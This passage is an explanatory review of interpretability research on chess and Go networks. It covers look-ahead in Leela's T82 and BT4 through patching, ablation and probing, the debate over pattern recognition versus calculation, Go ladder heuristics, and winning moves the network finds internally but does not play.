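Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. A fall of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.6, which lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, or one of 90% to 58%.

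In the knight puzzle, the most important square changes from layer to layer. In early layers it is h6, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In late layers it is g6, also as expected, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook would land two moves later.

The same pattern holds on average across the whole set. At layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14), patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88. Jenner and colleagues also measured the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. Those maxima averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%. Because this comparison uses whichever of the other squares mattered most in each puzzle, the third move's square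 is unlikely to stand out only because it is in a busy part of the board.

The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it lands on a square of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. They also don't know why target squares matter so much more than source squares.

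Patching the third move's square lowered the network's estimated chance of winning as well as its prior for the correct move. This is expected, because the value and policy outputs share almost all of the network.

### A single connection between two squares

In the knight puzzle, the important information is on h4 in the middle layers and on g6 in the late ones. In a transformer, attention heads carry it from one square to the other. T82 has 24 heads in each layer, or 360 in total. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other, so each head has 64 × 64, or 4,096, attention weights in any position.

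Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12, known as L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, that connection runs from h4 to g6.

They then tested the connection by attention ablation, which sets chosen attention weights to zero. Ablating this one weight reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability from 50% to 18%. Ablating the head's other 4,095 weights instead had a much smaller effect.

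Removing just one of T82's roughly 1.5 million attention weights can change its choice of move. In most puzzles, though, the effect was below 1.5. Other heads may carry the same information, or the first move may have enough support without that information.

Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. "Time" here means the order of moves in the game, since everything inside the network happens in one forward pass.

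The result for L12H12 applies mainly to sacrifices. In puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, zeroing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than zeroing the single one. The head may have a different function in those puzzles. The other experiments showed the same general pattern there, but with weaker effects.

### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

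To benefit from representing the rook on h4, T82 also has to compute what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues found heads that might help, whose largest weights connect squares one move apart for a particular piece. By inspecting the weights in random positions, they identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly through the network.

Of these heads, the researchers restricted only those for the piece that makes the third move, stopping them from carrying information out of that move's target square. They left open the connection to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move. In the knight puzzle, this would stop the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to any square except d4. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but it would have more trouble computing that the move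 gives checkmate.

The test used only puzzles whose solutions continue after the third move, so that the network had further consequences of that move to compute. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 after the blocking. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a randomly chosen square, had little effect.

This intervention affected far more puzzles than removing one weight in L12H12, but it also removed many more connections. Jenner and colleagues note that these heads probably have simpler uses too, such as working out which pieces attack each other in the current position. The comparison with other pieces and squares makes it unlikely that the intervention only damaged the network in a general way, but it doesn't show exactly what the heads compute.

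### Reading the third move from the activations

Patching and ablation show that a square matters but don't identify what the network stores there. For this, Jenner and colleagues used probing, the method Lovering and colleagues applied to concepts in Hex. Their probe predicts where the third move will land by giving each square *y* a score:

score(*y*) = (U · h_y) · (V · h_1)

- h_y is the list of activations on square *y*.
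- h_1 is the list on the first move's target square, which the researchers can read from the network's output.
- U and V are matrices that the probe learns. Each reduces a list of 768 numbers to 32.

The formula omits a constant that is the same for every square. The probe predicts the square with the highest score, and its form is modeled on how an attention head such as L12H12 computes its weights. Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

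Accuracy mostly increased from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Random guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time. A second probe predicted the square the piece would come from.

The probe might have scored highly by learning to solve the puzzles itself, even if the network hadn't computed the move. As a control, Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of T82 with random weights, and it reached only 15%. A random network still passes on some information about where the pieces are, which may be why the control did better than guessing. The difference between 15% and 92% comes from what T82 learned in training.

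However, the control doesn't show that T82 uses the information. Jenner told Filan that with the probe alone, he would have worried about any claim about the network's mechanism. The patching and ablation experiments do show that the network uses something on these squares, but connecting those results to future moves takes more interpretation, so the argument for look-ahead depends on combining the experiments with the probe.

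A stronger test would be to write a different future move into the activations and see whether the network changes its present move to match. Jenner said the team had no such result. Removing the direction the probe had learned often made the network play worse, but so did other changes to the activations.

### Five and seven moves into a line

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to longer lines, using the same modified version of T82. Because the earlier results had depended on where the opponent's reply lands, Cruz labeled the puzzles by the squares their moves land on. Each digit in a label stands for a square, and a repeated digit means a later move lands on the same square. The knight puzzle is labeled 112 because its first two moves land on g6 and its third lands elsewhere.

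| Label | Where the moves land | Effect of patching the third move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent replies on the first move's square, and the third move goes elsewhere | Strongest |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate |
| 122 | The player's third move lands where the opponent has just moved | Weakest |

Later moves follow a similar pattern. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent's first two replies each capture on the square the player just moved to, and the fifth move lands on a new square. Patching that new square had a strong effect. In an 11233 puzzle, the fifth move lands on the square the opponent just moved to, and patching that square had almost no effect.

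Cruz takes this as a sign that T82 processes the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways. The head L12H12 gives some support, since in 11223 puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's. But in 12334 puzzles, the proposed rule predicts that it will mainly carry information from the fifth move's square, and it mainly carries information from the third's instead.

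To study the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, Cruz collected about 2,200 more puzzles. Finding that many meant relaxing the filters to allow the weak network to give the first move a prior of up to 20% and to drop the requirement that the opponent's reply be obvious. Patching the seventh move's square had a small but measurable effect in most groups. In the group Cruz examined most closely, the probe predicted the square only slightly better than a probe on a random network did. The evidence is far weaker than for the third move, and Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of T82's look-ahead.

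Probes also predicted the opponent's moves with high accuracy in puzzles where every move lands on a different square, even though patching those squares had little effect. T82 apparently represents the replies, but either it uses them less directly or patching one square at a time fails to detect how it uses them. The opponent's second reply was harder to predict than the player's move after it.

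Different heads mattered in different positions. L12H12 had its largest effect in puzzles of type 112, especially those ending in checkmate, while L12H17 mattered more in longer lines that don't end in checkmate. In puzzles of types 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz's minimum group size was only 50 puzzles, so some of the finer distinctions come from small samples.

### Two candidate lines

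Jenner and colleagues followed only one line in each puzzle, so their experiments can't show whether T82 compares several lines, as a tree search does. Cruz looked for positions where the network rates its top two first moves about equally and each move has a clear continuation.

Only 609 of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles met the conditions. T82 had to give the first move of each of two lines a prior of at least 30%, and then give at least 70% to the reply and to the third move. One of the lines had to be the correct solution, which had to be three moves long and not end in checkmate. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares. The altered positions used for patching also had to suit both lines.

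Suppose the lines are A and B. Patching the target square of B's first move made T82 more likely to choose A's first move, as expected. Patching the target square of B's third move often had the same effect, and patching that of A's third move often made T82 more likely to choose B's first move. The follow-ups in both lines therefore seem to influence the choice. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with one line and varied between groups. Cruz reports results for four groups, of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

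This is evidence that T82 represents two lines at once, but it doesn't show that the network compares them as a search would. The priors must add up to 1, so lowering B's prior raises A's. Suppose A and B each have a prior of 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 before the network converts scores into probabilities, A's prior rises to 63%, even though A's score hasn't changed. A network that evaluated the lines separately would give the same result.

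L12H12 fits this simpler account. In the two-line puzzles, it carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with little sign that information passed between the lines. In a tree search, the results found so far determine which line the program examines next. Cruz's experiment doesn't test whether the network does this.

Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about BT4, the newer Leela network. They broke its computation into many small components, called features, and measured how much each one affected the network's two most probable moves. They then compared the 100 most influential features for each move. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their combined features, or about 13 of each move's 100. Randomly chosen sets would share only 0.17%.

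The overlap was 1.63% when BT4 clearly preferred one move and 8.39% when it was undecided. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for its rival. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network processes candidate moves largely in parallel. They connect this with the network's design, which scores each move from its own source and target squares. If so, much of the comparison could happen only at the end, when the network turns the scores into probabilities. In one example, their method also recovers the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found.

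Informal tests suggest more interaction between lines. Jenner told Filan about a few puzzles in which either of two first moves leads to checkmate. Intervening on one of the moves left the network's value high. Intervening on both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined, as though the value depended on at least one of the mates being available. This resembles search, where a player needs only one good option on their turn. But Jenner and his colleagues never ran this test on a large set of puzzles or published it.

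Cruz found no Lichess puzzles in which both of the network's top moves lead to checkmate on the third move, so constructed some by hand. In these, L12H12 also connected the third move of one line with the first move of the other. In one of the positions, T82 played neither mating line, so such positions may be too unusual to show how it normally works.

### How often look-ahead matters

None of these studies measured how often look-ahead affects T82's choices in ordinary play. Lichess puzzles are already unusual moments from games, and Jenner and colleagues kept only the 2.5% that best suited their purpose. Some of the selected puzzles still showed no effect. Jenner said he could find a plausible reason in many of the cases the team examined, but acknowledged that readers might not be convinced.

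He guesses that the network always does some look-ahead, because a network probably has trouble switching off part of its computation completely. In many positions, simpler cues may be enough to find the move, so blocking the look-ahead wouldn't change the answer. If so, patching and ablation will underestimate how often the network represents future moves, though not how often it depends on them.

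Jenner and colleagues also can't tell from the experiments how T82 uses a future move. It might start with an attractive later move, such as the rook's checkmate on h4, and favour a first move that prepares it. Or it might start with several first moves and evaluate the best follow-up to each, which is closer to what a tree search does. Cruz adds that the results might reflect sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning.

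A researcher can run the same tests on a single position where the raw network plays a brilliant move. If patching the square of a later move makes the network no longer choose a sacrifice, while patching other squares doesn't, the later move probably contributed to the choice. A null result would be harder to interpret, since the network might represent the line in a form that patching one square doesn't disrupt.

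## Whether the network calculates or recognises patterns

The look-ahead experiments show that T82 relies on information about the square of a later move, but not how it obtains that information. It might work through the moves and evaluate where they lead, or it might recognise a familiar arrangement of pieces in which a certain first move usually succeeds. A chess player with the username p.b. argued for the second explanation in the comments on the LessWrong forum post where Jenner and colleagues announced their results.

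### Patterns that span several moves

The objection uses the puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then checkmates with the rook on h4. A network could learn from many games that this sacrifice is often good when Black's king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With further training, it would also learn exceptions. The sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. The network would then have learned a multi-move pattern, which is a single pattern that includes conditions on the squares of later moves.

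A network that relies on such a pattern still has to represent whether the rook can use h4. Replacing its activations on h4 would therefore disrupt its choice, as happened in T82, even if it never calculated the line. According to p.b., these methods can't distinguish pattern recognition from look-ahead even in principle, because any network that handles such positions correctly has to process this information somehow.

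The proposed difference is in how well the network generalises. A look-ahead algorithm combines general abilities, such as predicting a move and evaluating the position that follows. Even if no training game showed a bishop dropping back to h6 to stop this checkmate, the algorithm would find the defence, because it would check Black's replies to the rook move. A pattern wouldn't include the exception until the network had trained on examples of it. A network that relies on patterns therefore needs far more data, and it should fail on tactics missing from its training data.

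p.b. proposed a thought experiment to test whether a network calculates or recognises patterns. The network learns both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate. One type of tactic is left out of the checkmate examples but kept in the move examples, so the network learns which moves to play in these positions but not that they end in checkmate. If it can follow its own moves to the end, it should predict the checkmate anyway. p.b. expected it to fail almost every time. Jenner expected it to succeed if the missing tactic was narrow, but was less sure about a broad category such as all back-rank mates, where a rook or queen checkmates a king trapped on its own first row.

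Jenner also doubted that there is a clear boundary between recognition and calculation. A network might recognise the bishop's defence only against a rook on h4, against a rook anywhere on the h-file, or against any rook checkmate. It might even apply the idea to a rook that traps a queen. Each version is more general than the one before, and it is hard to say where recognition becomes calculation. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, since some attention heads seem to do the same job in a broad range of positions.

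For p.b., looking ahead means following the moves to a new position and finding out what is there, whether or not the search is broad. This gives near certainty even in a combination the player has never seen. In a fast game, p.b. would play the knight sacrifice on sight, whereas calculating takes effort and goes one move at a time.

Later evidence fits both calculation and pattern recognition. The head L12H12 responds to similar sequences of squares early and late in a line. This is more general than recognising a memorised position, but Cruz describes it as a sign of "general pattern-matching mechanisms across time".

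### A test on composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. tested Leela's existing network by comparing its choice of move with its value output, which estimates the chance of winning. If the network picks the first move of a forced checkmate because it has computed the checkmate, the value should be very high. If it only recognises a promising move, the value may stay moderate.

The test used composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from games and usually have surprising solutions. Learned patterns should therefore help less than in ordinary puzzles. An initial 193,704 problems came from the website of the Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. Removing those with altered rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424, all with White to move and win.

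In many of these problems, White is so far ahead that several moves win, and the challenge is to find the fastest checkmate. Leela's training doesn't reward faster wins, so p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. In 1,274 of those, White could force checkmate in fewer than ten moves.

The network chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. The other results differ from those expected of a player who calculates.

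| Measure | A player who calculates | Leela's network |
|---|---|---|
| Success on longer checkmates | Lower, because there is more to work out | Higher overall |
| Estimated chance of winning after finding the right move | Very high, though lower for long lines | About 40%, whatever the length |
| The same estimate in unsolved problems | Much lower | About 30% |
| White far behind in material | A checkmate outweighs the missing pieces | The estimate falls to about zero, even in solved problems |

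The success on longer checkmates may come from how people compose problems. As p.b. suggests, a short problem probably needs a more surprising first move, because the composer has fewer later moves to make interesting. The gap between 40% and 30% may also reflect differences between the positions, so it doesn't show that finding the solution raised the network's estimate.

The length of the checkmates also complicates the result. Counting both players' moves, a mate in two takes three moves and a mate in four takes seven, which is about as far as Cruz found any look-ahead in T82. A moderate value for a mate in eight is therefore unsurprising. The shortest problems are more informative because their checkmates are within that range, yet the network was no more confident about them.

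The critic accepted that the network might combine pattern recognition with some look-ahead, but claimed to have ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of its strength.

### Jenner's replies

Jenner thought that many of the problems were too hard for the network. It could then get the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural for reasons unrelated to why it wins. This would explain why the network chose the correct move but gave it a moderate value. To guard against such luck, he and his colleagues had discarded puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. Finding the first move in the remaining puzzles was better evidence that T82 had detected the tactic.

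The critic had considered the same filter but expected a different complaint. If problems are chosen because a small transformer fails to solve them, and a bigger one then also does badly, the test could look designed to make transformers fail.

Jenner agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength. He had already written under his own post that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. But he didn't accept that one set of unusual problems could rule out a larger role.

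The two also agree that most of the network's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. They differ on what learning to search would involve. According to p.b., a network that learns a search algorithm should reach a turning point after which it needs much less stored knowledge, as happens when some small networks learn simple tasks. Jenner places networks on a scale from a plain look-up table to a tree search with no rules of thumb. He puts Leela far from both ends and doesn't expect a turning point along the scale.

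They discussed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one king. A general look-ahead algorithm should transfer to this task, whereas patterns from normal play should help little. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition, so even a positive result might not settle the question.

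The puzzles used by Jenner and colleagues come from real games, so T82 has probably trained on many similar tactics. They can show that its choice depends on a later move, but not that it could calculate an unfamiliar combination. The composed problems are unfamiliar, but nobody removed those with natural first moves or those too hard for the network. They show that T82 can choose the right move without recognising that the position is winning, though this doesn't establish that it solves the puzzles from games the same way, because there disrupting the later move also lowered its value estimate. Short composed checkmates that a weaker network fails to solve would test both claims better.

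Results for the newer network BT4 confirm how much the choice of positions matters. Lin and colleagues tested it without search on Lichess checkmate puzzles, using 20,000 positions for each length from mate in one to mate in four and 5,000 for mate in five. Its accuracy fell from 99.6% for mate in one to 89.0% for mate in three and 70.7% for mate in five.

P.b. expected this decline from a player who calculates, but didn't find it. The decline doesn't prove that the network calculates, because longer patterns are also rarer and have more exceptions. Longer puzzles also gave the network more chances to go wrong if a puzzle counted as solved only when every move was right.

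### Positions unlike the training data

Researchers can also test generalisation by controlling what the network trains on. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move, using the training positions that Ruoss and colleagues had collected. They first removed every position that can arise only after a pawn promotion (0.43% of the data), such as one where White has three queens or one side has two bishops on squares of the same colour.

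The researchers then tested the network on the kinds of positions they had removed, and on artificial boards with two kings, two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles like the training data | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions like the training data | 100% | 56.3% |
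| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Artificial boards with rooks and knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The small drop on puzzles shows that the network can solve them without having seen the particular combination of pieces in training. But a third queen may have little to do with a puzzle's tactic, which could be one the network learned from ordinary positions. Among game positions, those with extra pieces had a much lower match rate. These positions tend to come late in the game, when several moves may be equally good, so part of the drop may come from how Mészáros and colleagues scored the moves.

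This problem is worse on the artificial boards. White has so many pieces that a large number of moves probably win, so matching Stockfish's top move means little. The illegal moves are clearer evidence. An algorithm that applied the rules of chess to each piece would play legally on any board, however strange, but this network played illegal moves in almost a tenth of the positions.

The results support Jenner's view that generalisation comes in degrees. They don't settle the dispute about Leela, because the tested network is a different one that learned from Stockfish's choices, and the tests measured only its moves, not how it computed them.

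### Separate pathways for candidate moves

Lin and colleagues looked for the computation itself in BT4. The numbers inside a network are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated calculations, so the researchers trained substitutes for the parts of each layer. These approximate the original outputs using a larger set of features. One kind replaces the processing within each square, and the other replaces the attention that carries information between squares. Each has 16,384 features per layer, of which only 30 are active on any square.

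Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. One responds to the opponent's knights, and another to squares that an opposing rook covers along its row. A move's pathway consists of the features whose removal changes the move's probability most, together with the connections between them.

Lin and colleagues applied this to the position in which BT4 would have missed an immediate checkmate, the queen capture on h7. The pathway for that move represents that White's bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7 and that Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend that square. When the researchers changed the activations to represent the rook as defending h7, the checkmate's prior fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

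White's pawn on g2 plays no part in the checkmate, but removing it from the board raised the prior to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn there and removing only the feature that detects it raised the prior to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's position seem secure, which biases the network towards a more cautious move. A player who had calculated the queen capture would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn. In this position, BT4 appears to weigh many cues together, and an irrelevant one outweighs the facts that decide the game.

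In other positions, the network's processing looks more like calculation. In the knight puzzle from the objection, the pathway for the sacrifice includes the pawn that can capture on g6 and features for a rook attack on h4, and information flows from h4 back to g6. This account is more detailed than the one from activation patching, but p.b.'s objection still applies, because the network would need the same information to recognise a multi-move pattern.

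BT4 also finds a harder sacrifice, knight to e5, which is the only move that keeps White's advantage. It gives the move a prior of 42.7%, while a human rated above 2,100 might prefer a routine bishop move. The pathway includes a future queen check on f7 and a likely reply by Black's queen, along with general benefits such as opening a file for a rook. It doesn't explicitly represent how White's knights work together against c3. The network can therefore find a surprising move by combining a few specific future moves with general features of the position, without representing everything that makes the move good.

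The pathways for different candidate moves share few features and have little effect on each other. In positions where BT4 strongly prefers one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average and those in the rival move's pathway by 1.8%.

A tree search can use thousands of visits on one difficult line, and when it finds a reply that refutes the leading move, it shifts later visits to other moves. BT4 puts every position through the same 15 layers and has no obvious equivalent of abandoning a refuted line and starting another.

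This is evidence against a tree search inside the network but not against look-ahead, since a pathway could still represent a move, the reply and the follow-up. Jenner had drawn the same distinction. A network might look ahead without searching by examining one promising line and falling back on a safe move by rule of thumb if the line turned out badly. But he strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines. The substitutes also reproduce BT4's layers imperfectly (they account for at least 60% of the variation in the outputs), so the pathways may interact in ways that the features don't capture.

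The number of layers may limit how far a network can look ahead. A commenter on Jenner's post pointed out that Ruoss and colleagues' transformers seemed to stop improving at about eight layers, and took this as a sign that such networks have trouble learning to look further ahead.

### Reading ladders in Go

Ladders in Go are a simpler test because they are long forced sequences with a regular shape. The attacker threatens to capture some stones, the defender extends them, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board. When the ladder reaches the edge, the attacker captures all the chased stones, unless one of the defender's other stones, called a ladder breaker, is in the way. A player can predict the result by imagining every move, or just by checking whether the path is clear.

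*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied how Leela Zero makes this judgement. Leela Zero is an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero with a 40-layer convolutional network. It suits the question better than KataGo because its network has to work out ladders from the stones alone, whereas KataGo's receives information about them as input.

Du built 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for a ladder breaker. The raw network gave the move that continues the ladder an average prior of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

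Du used activation patching to find where this difference came from. In each layer, the network stores 256 numbers for every point on the board, and a channel is one of these numbers taken across all the points. Du copied channel 118 alone from the board with the breaker to the board without it, in the first five layers only. This reproduced 79.9% of the difference on a logarithmic scale, enough to lower a prior of 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel reproduced 15.7%.

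This judgement appears almost as early in the network as it can. Information in Leela Zero travels at most two points in any direction per layer, so in one of Du's examples a breaker needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move. Channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards by then, which leaves few layers for playing out the ladder one move at a time.

The activations of some other channels followed the ladder's expected path, as if simulating it, but these channels had no causal role in the network's judgement. Du concluded that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics instead of an internal search.

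Channel 118 doesn't recognise ladders either. When Du moved a stone to remove the ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely but the channel stayed almost the same. It seems to detect stones in certain places, and later layers use that information if there is a ladder.

The way the network generalises is also consistent with recognising learned patterns. It judged unusually short or long ladders much less accurately, so Du used only two starting lengths. Long ladders are rare in training because players seldom play them out. The network also has separate mechanisms for the four diagonal directions, although the same reasoning works in all of them.

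Du tested only simple ladders with a single breaker, where checking the path gives the right answer without calculation. The result shows that a network can judge the outcome of a long forced line without representing the moves one by one. It doesn't show that Leela's chess network also relies on a shortcut, because a chess combination has no such regular path.

Such shortcuts can fail on rare shapes. An expert Go player who commented on Du's study mentioned positions in which Leela Zero fails to recognise that a large group is one move from capture. He also suggested a cause for the weakness to cyclic groups. A group with two eyes (separate empty spaces inside it) can't be captured, and a network that passes partial counts of eyes from stone to stone might count the same eye repeatedly as the counts travel around a ring, and so treat the ring as permanently safe. He had found the same misjudgement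 in all four independently trained programs he tested.

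## Winning moves the network finds internally but does not play

A network can favour the winning move partway through a forward pass and still output a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected thousands of chess puzzles where this happens in T82, the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. Leela solves nearly all of these puzzles when it uses search, even though the search has no access to the network's intermediate layers.

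### Reading a move from every layer

T82 normally computes its move probabilities only after the last of its 15 layers. To get probabilities from an earlier layer, Sandmann and colleagues removed the updates that all later layers would make and passed the activations to the policy output. This technique, called the logit lens, was first used on language models. The standard version doesn't work on T82 because the network also rescales its activations within every layer, so Sandmann and colleagues kept the later layers' rescaling.

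They then had the policies from different layers play chess against each other. Each pair played 200 openings, once from each side, and the policies always chose their most probable move.

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0, the first | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13, the second to last | 1,670 |
| Layer 14, the full network | 2,268 |

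Strength barely improves in the middle layers and then rises by over 1,100 points in the last three. The ratings suggest that the method extracts meaningful information, but they may understate the strength of the early layers. Leela's developers trained the policy output only on the final activations, so it may decode earlier ones incorrectly. Other versions of the method train a separate decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output. Sandmann and colleagues avoided this because it would have hidden the disagreements they wanted to study.

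The network's ranking of moves can change substantially from layer to layer. In positions from computer games, the intermediate layers' rankings had almost no correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12. In one puzzle that T82 solves, the winning knight sacrifice is the top move at layer 6, falls behind a queen check at layers 9 and 10, recovers, and falls behind a rook move at layer 12. The full network gives the sacrifice 87.5%.

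### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. T82 instead retreats the queen to c8, which loses.

| Policy read after | Queen captures on f1 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
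| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14, the full network | 5.8% | 37.0% |

In another puzzle, T82's mistake is less serious. The probability it gives a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88.0% at layer 10 to 12.1% in the output. Its top move is instead a rook check that Stockfish evaluates as roughly equal, so the network misses a win but doesn't lose the game.

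For the main experiments, Sandmann and colleagues used 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the same Lichess puzzles on which they tested the training search. They had kept only puzzles where T82 finds the player's later moves once the preceding moves have been played. This makes it more plausible that T82 had computed the solution, but it leaves out puzzles where the network would get a later move wrong.

Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning the player's material falls below its starting level at some point in the solution. Most of the correct first moves are checks (76.9%) or captures (77.9%), and many are both. In 68.3% of the puzzles, T82 plays a quiet move instead. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two.

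The puzzle selection favours sacrifices, as it did in the earlier look-ahead experiments, so a separate collection of 10,000 general puzzles gives a fairer comparison. In that collection, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. The solve rates that Sandmann and colleagues report imply that about 450 of T82's roughly 1,140 failures in this collection are forgotten puzzles. In the other failures, no layer ranks the correct move first.

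An intermediate layer can also rank the correct move first by luck, since many layers are checked on each puzzle and the early ones tend to favour captures. In the example with the capture on f1, layer 0 splits 98% of its probability among four queen captures, one of which wins. By layer 12, the other three together have only about 6%, so a simple preference for captures no longer explains the choice.

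### Whether the network looked ahead

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern as in solved ones. This suggests that the intermediate solutions don't come only from luck or crude preferences, because then the square of the player's next move shouldn't matter much.

Patching the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if this patch lowered the odds of the correct move more than 95% of patches to random squares did. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test, 85.9% met this criterion. Their probe identified the third move's square with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones.

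Removing the single connection in head L12H12 from the third move's square to the first move's square also reduced support for the correct move. In the example, the final probability of the capture on f1 fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. T82 therefore used information about the later move even though its output favoured a different first move.

These results show that look-ahead contributes to the correct move, but not that the intermediate solution depends on it. To test that dependence, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and layer 13 still ranked the correct move first. Removing the L12H12 connection displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other connections instead. Removing both the L12H12 connection and the corresponding one in L13H3, a second head that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, displaced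 the move in 44.4%.

The correct move therefore remained the top-ranked move in more than half of these puzzles. Information about the later move may have reached the first move's square by another route, or other features of the position may have been enough to identify the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, but conclude that the look-ahead mechanism operates normally in forgotten puzzles and that T82 computes the solution but does not use it. The evidence supports the first conclusion well across the set, but establishes the second for only some of the puzzles.

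### A late preference for safe play

The correct move usually loses its lead in the final layer. Each layer has an attention step, followed by a feed-forward step that processes each square separately. The correct move is on top in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles at layer 13, and in 63.4% after the last layer's attention step. The last feed-forward step then removes it from the top in every puzzle where it was leading.

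Sandmann and colleagues suspected that this late change reflects a learned preference for safe play. They used terms from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation, such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they measured how much the moves it favours would change a given term on average:

preference = Σ π · Δc

Here π is the probability the layer assigns to a move, and Δc is the change in the term after that move. If a layer assigns 70% probability to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10, its preference for king safety is 11.

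The researchers applied this to 10,000 positions from computer games. The early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent's pieces or expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This shift occurs in ordinary positions as well as puzzles, and in the same layers where playing strength rises fastest. Favouring caution may therefore help in general but lead to the wrong move when a sacrifice wins. BT4 might have missed a checkmate in one for a similar reason, as an irrelevant pawn seemed to shift its preference towards a more cautious move.

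### Steering the network away from safety

To test whether the preference causes the failures, Sandmann and colleagues changed it directly. For each term and layer, they calculated which change to the activations would most increase the network's preference for that term. They averaged these changes over many positions to get one direction, a list of 768 numbers to add to or subtract from the activations on every square. The positions came from ordinary computer games, not puzzles.

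On the general collection, the researchers chose the strength of each change using a random half of the puzzles and measured its effect on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. Making the network give less weight to the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, raising the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. As a control, they tested 50 random directions in the same way, which matters because the change was large, at half the typical size of the layer's activations. The main safety-related directions improved the solve rate far more than the random ones.

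With one fixed setting, T82 solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues then applied that setting to the separate set of forgotten puzzles, leaving out the few that also appear in the general collection, and T82 solved 71.7% of the rest. Because this set contains only failures, steering could not lower the solve rate. The general collection measures the overall effect better because it also includes puzzles that T82 solved without steering but failed with it.

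There, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles suggests that steering often restores a move that the late layers had suppressed. The other recoveries show that steering also makes the network more willing to play forcing moves, which tend to solve puzzles. That willingness could make T82 play worse in ordinary games.

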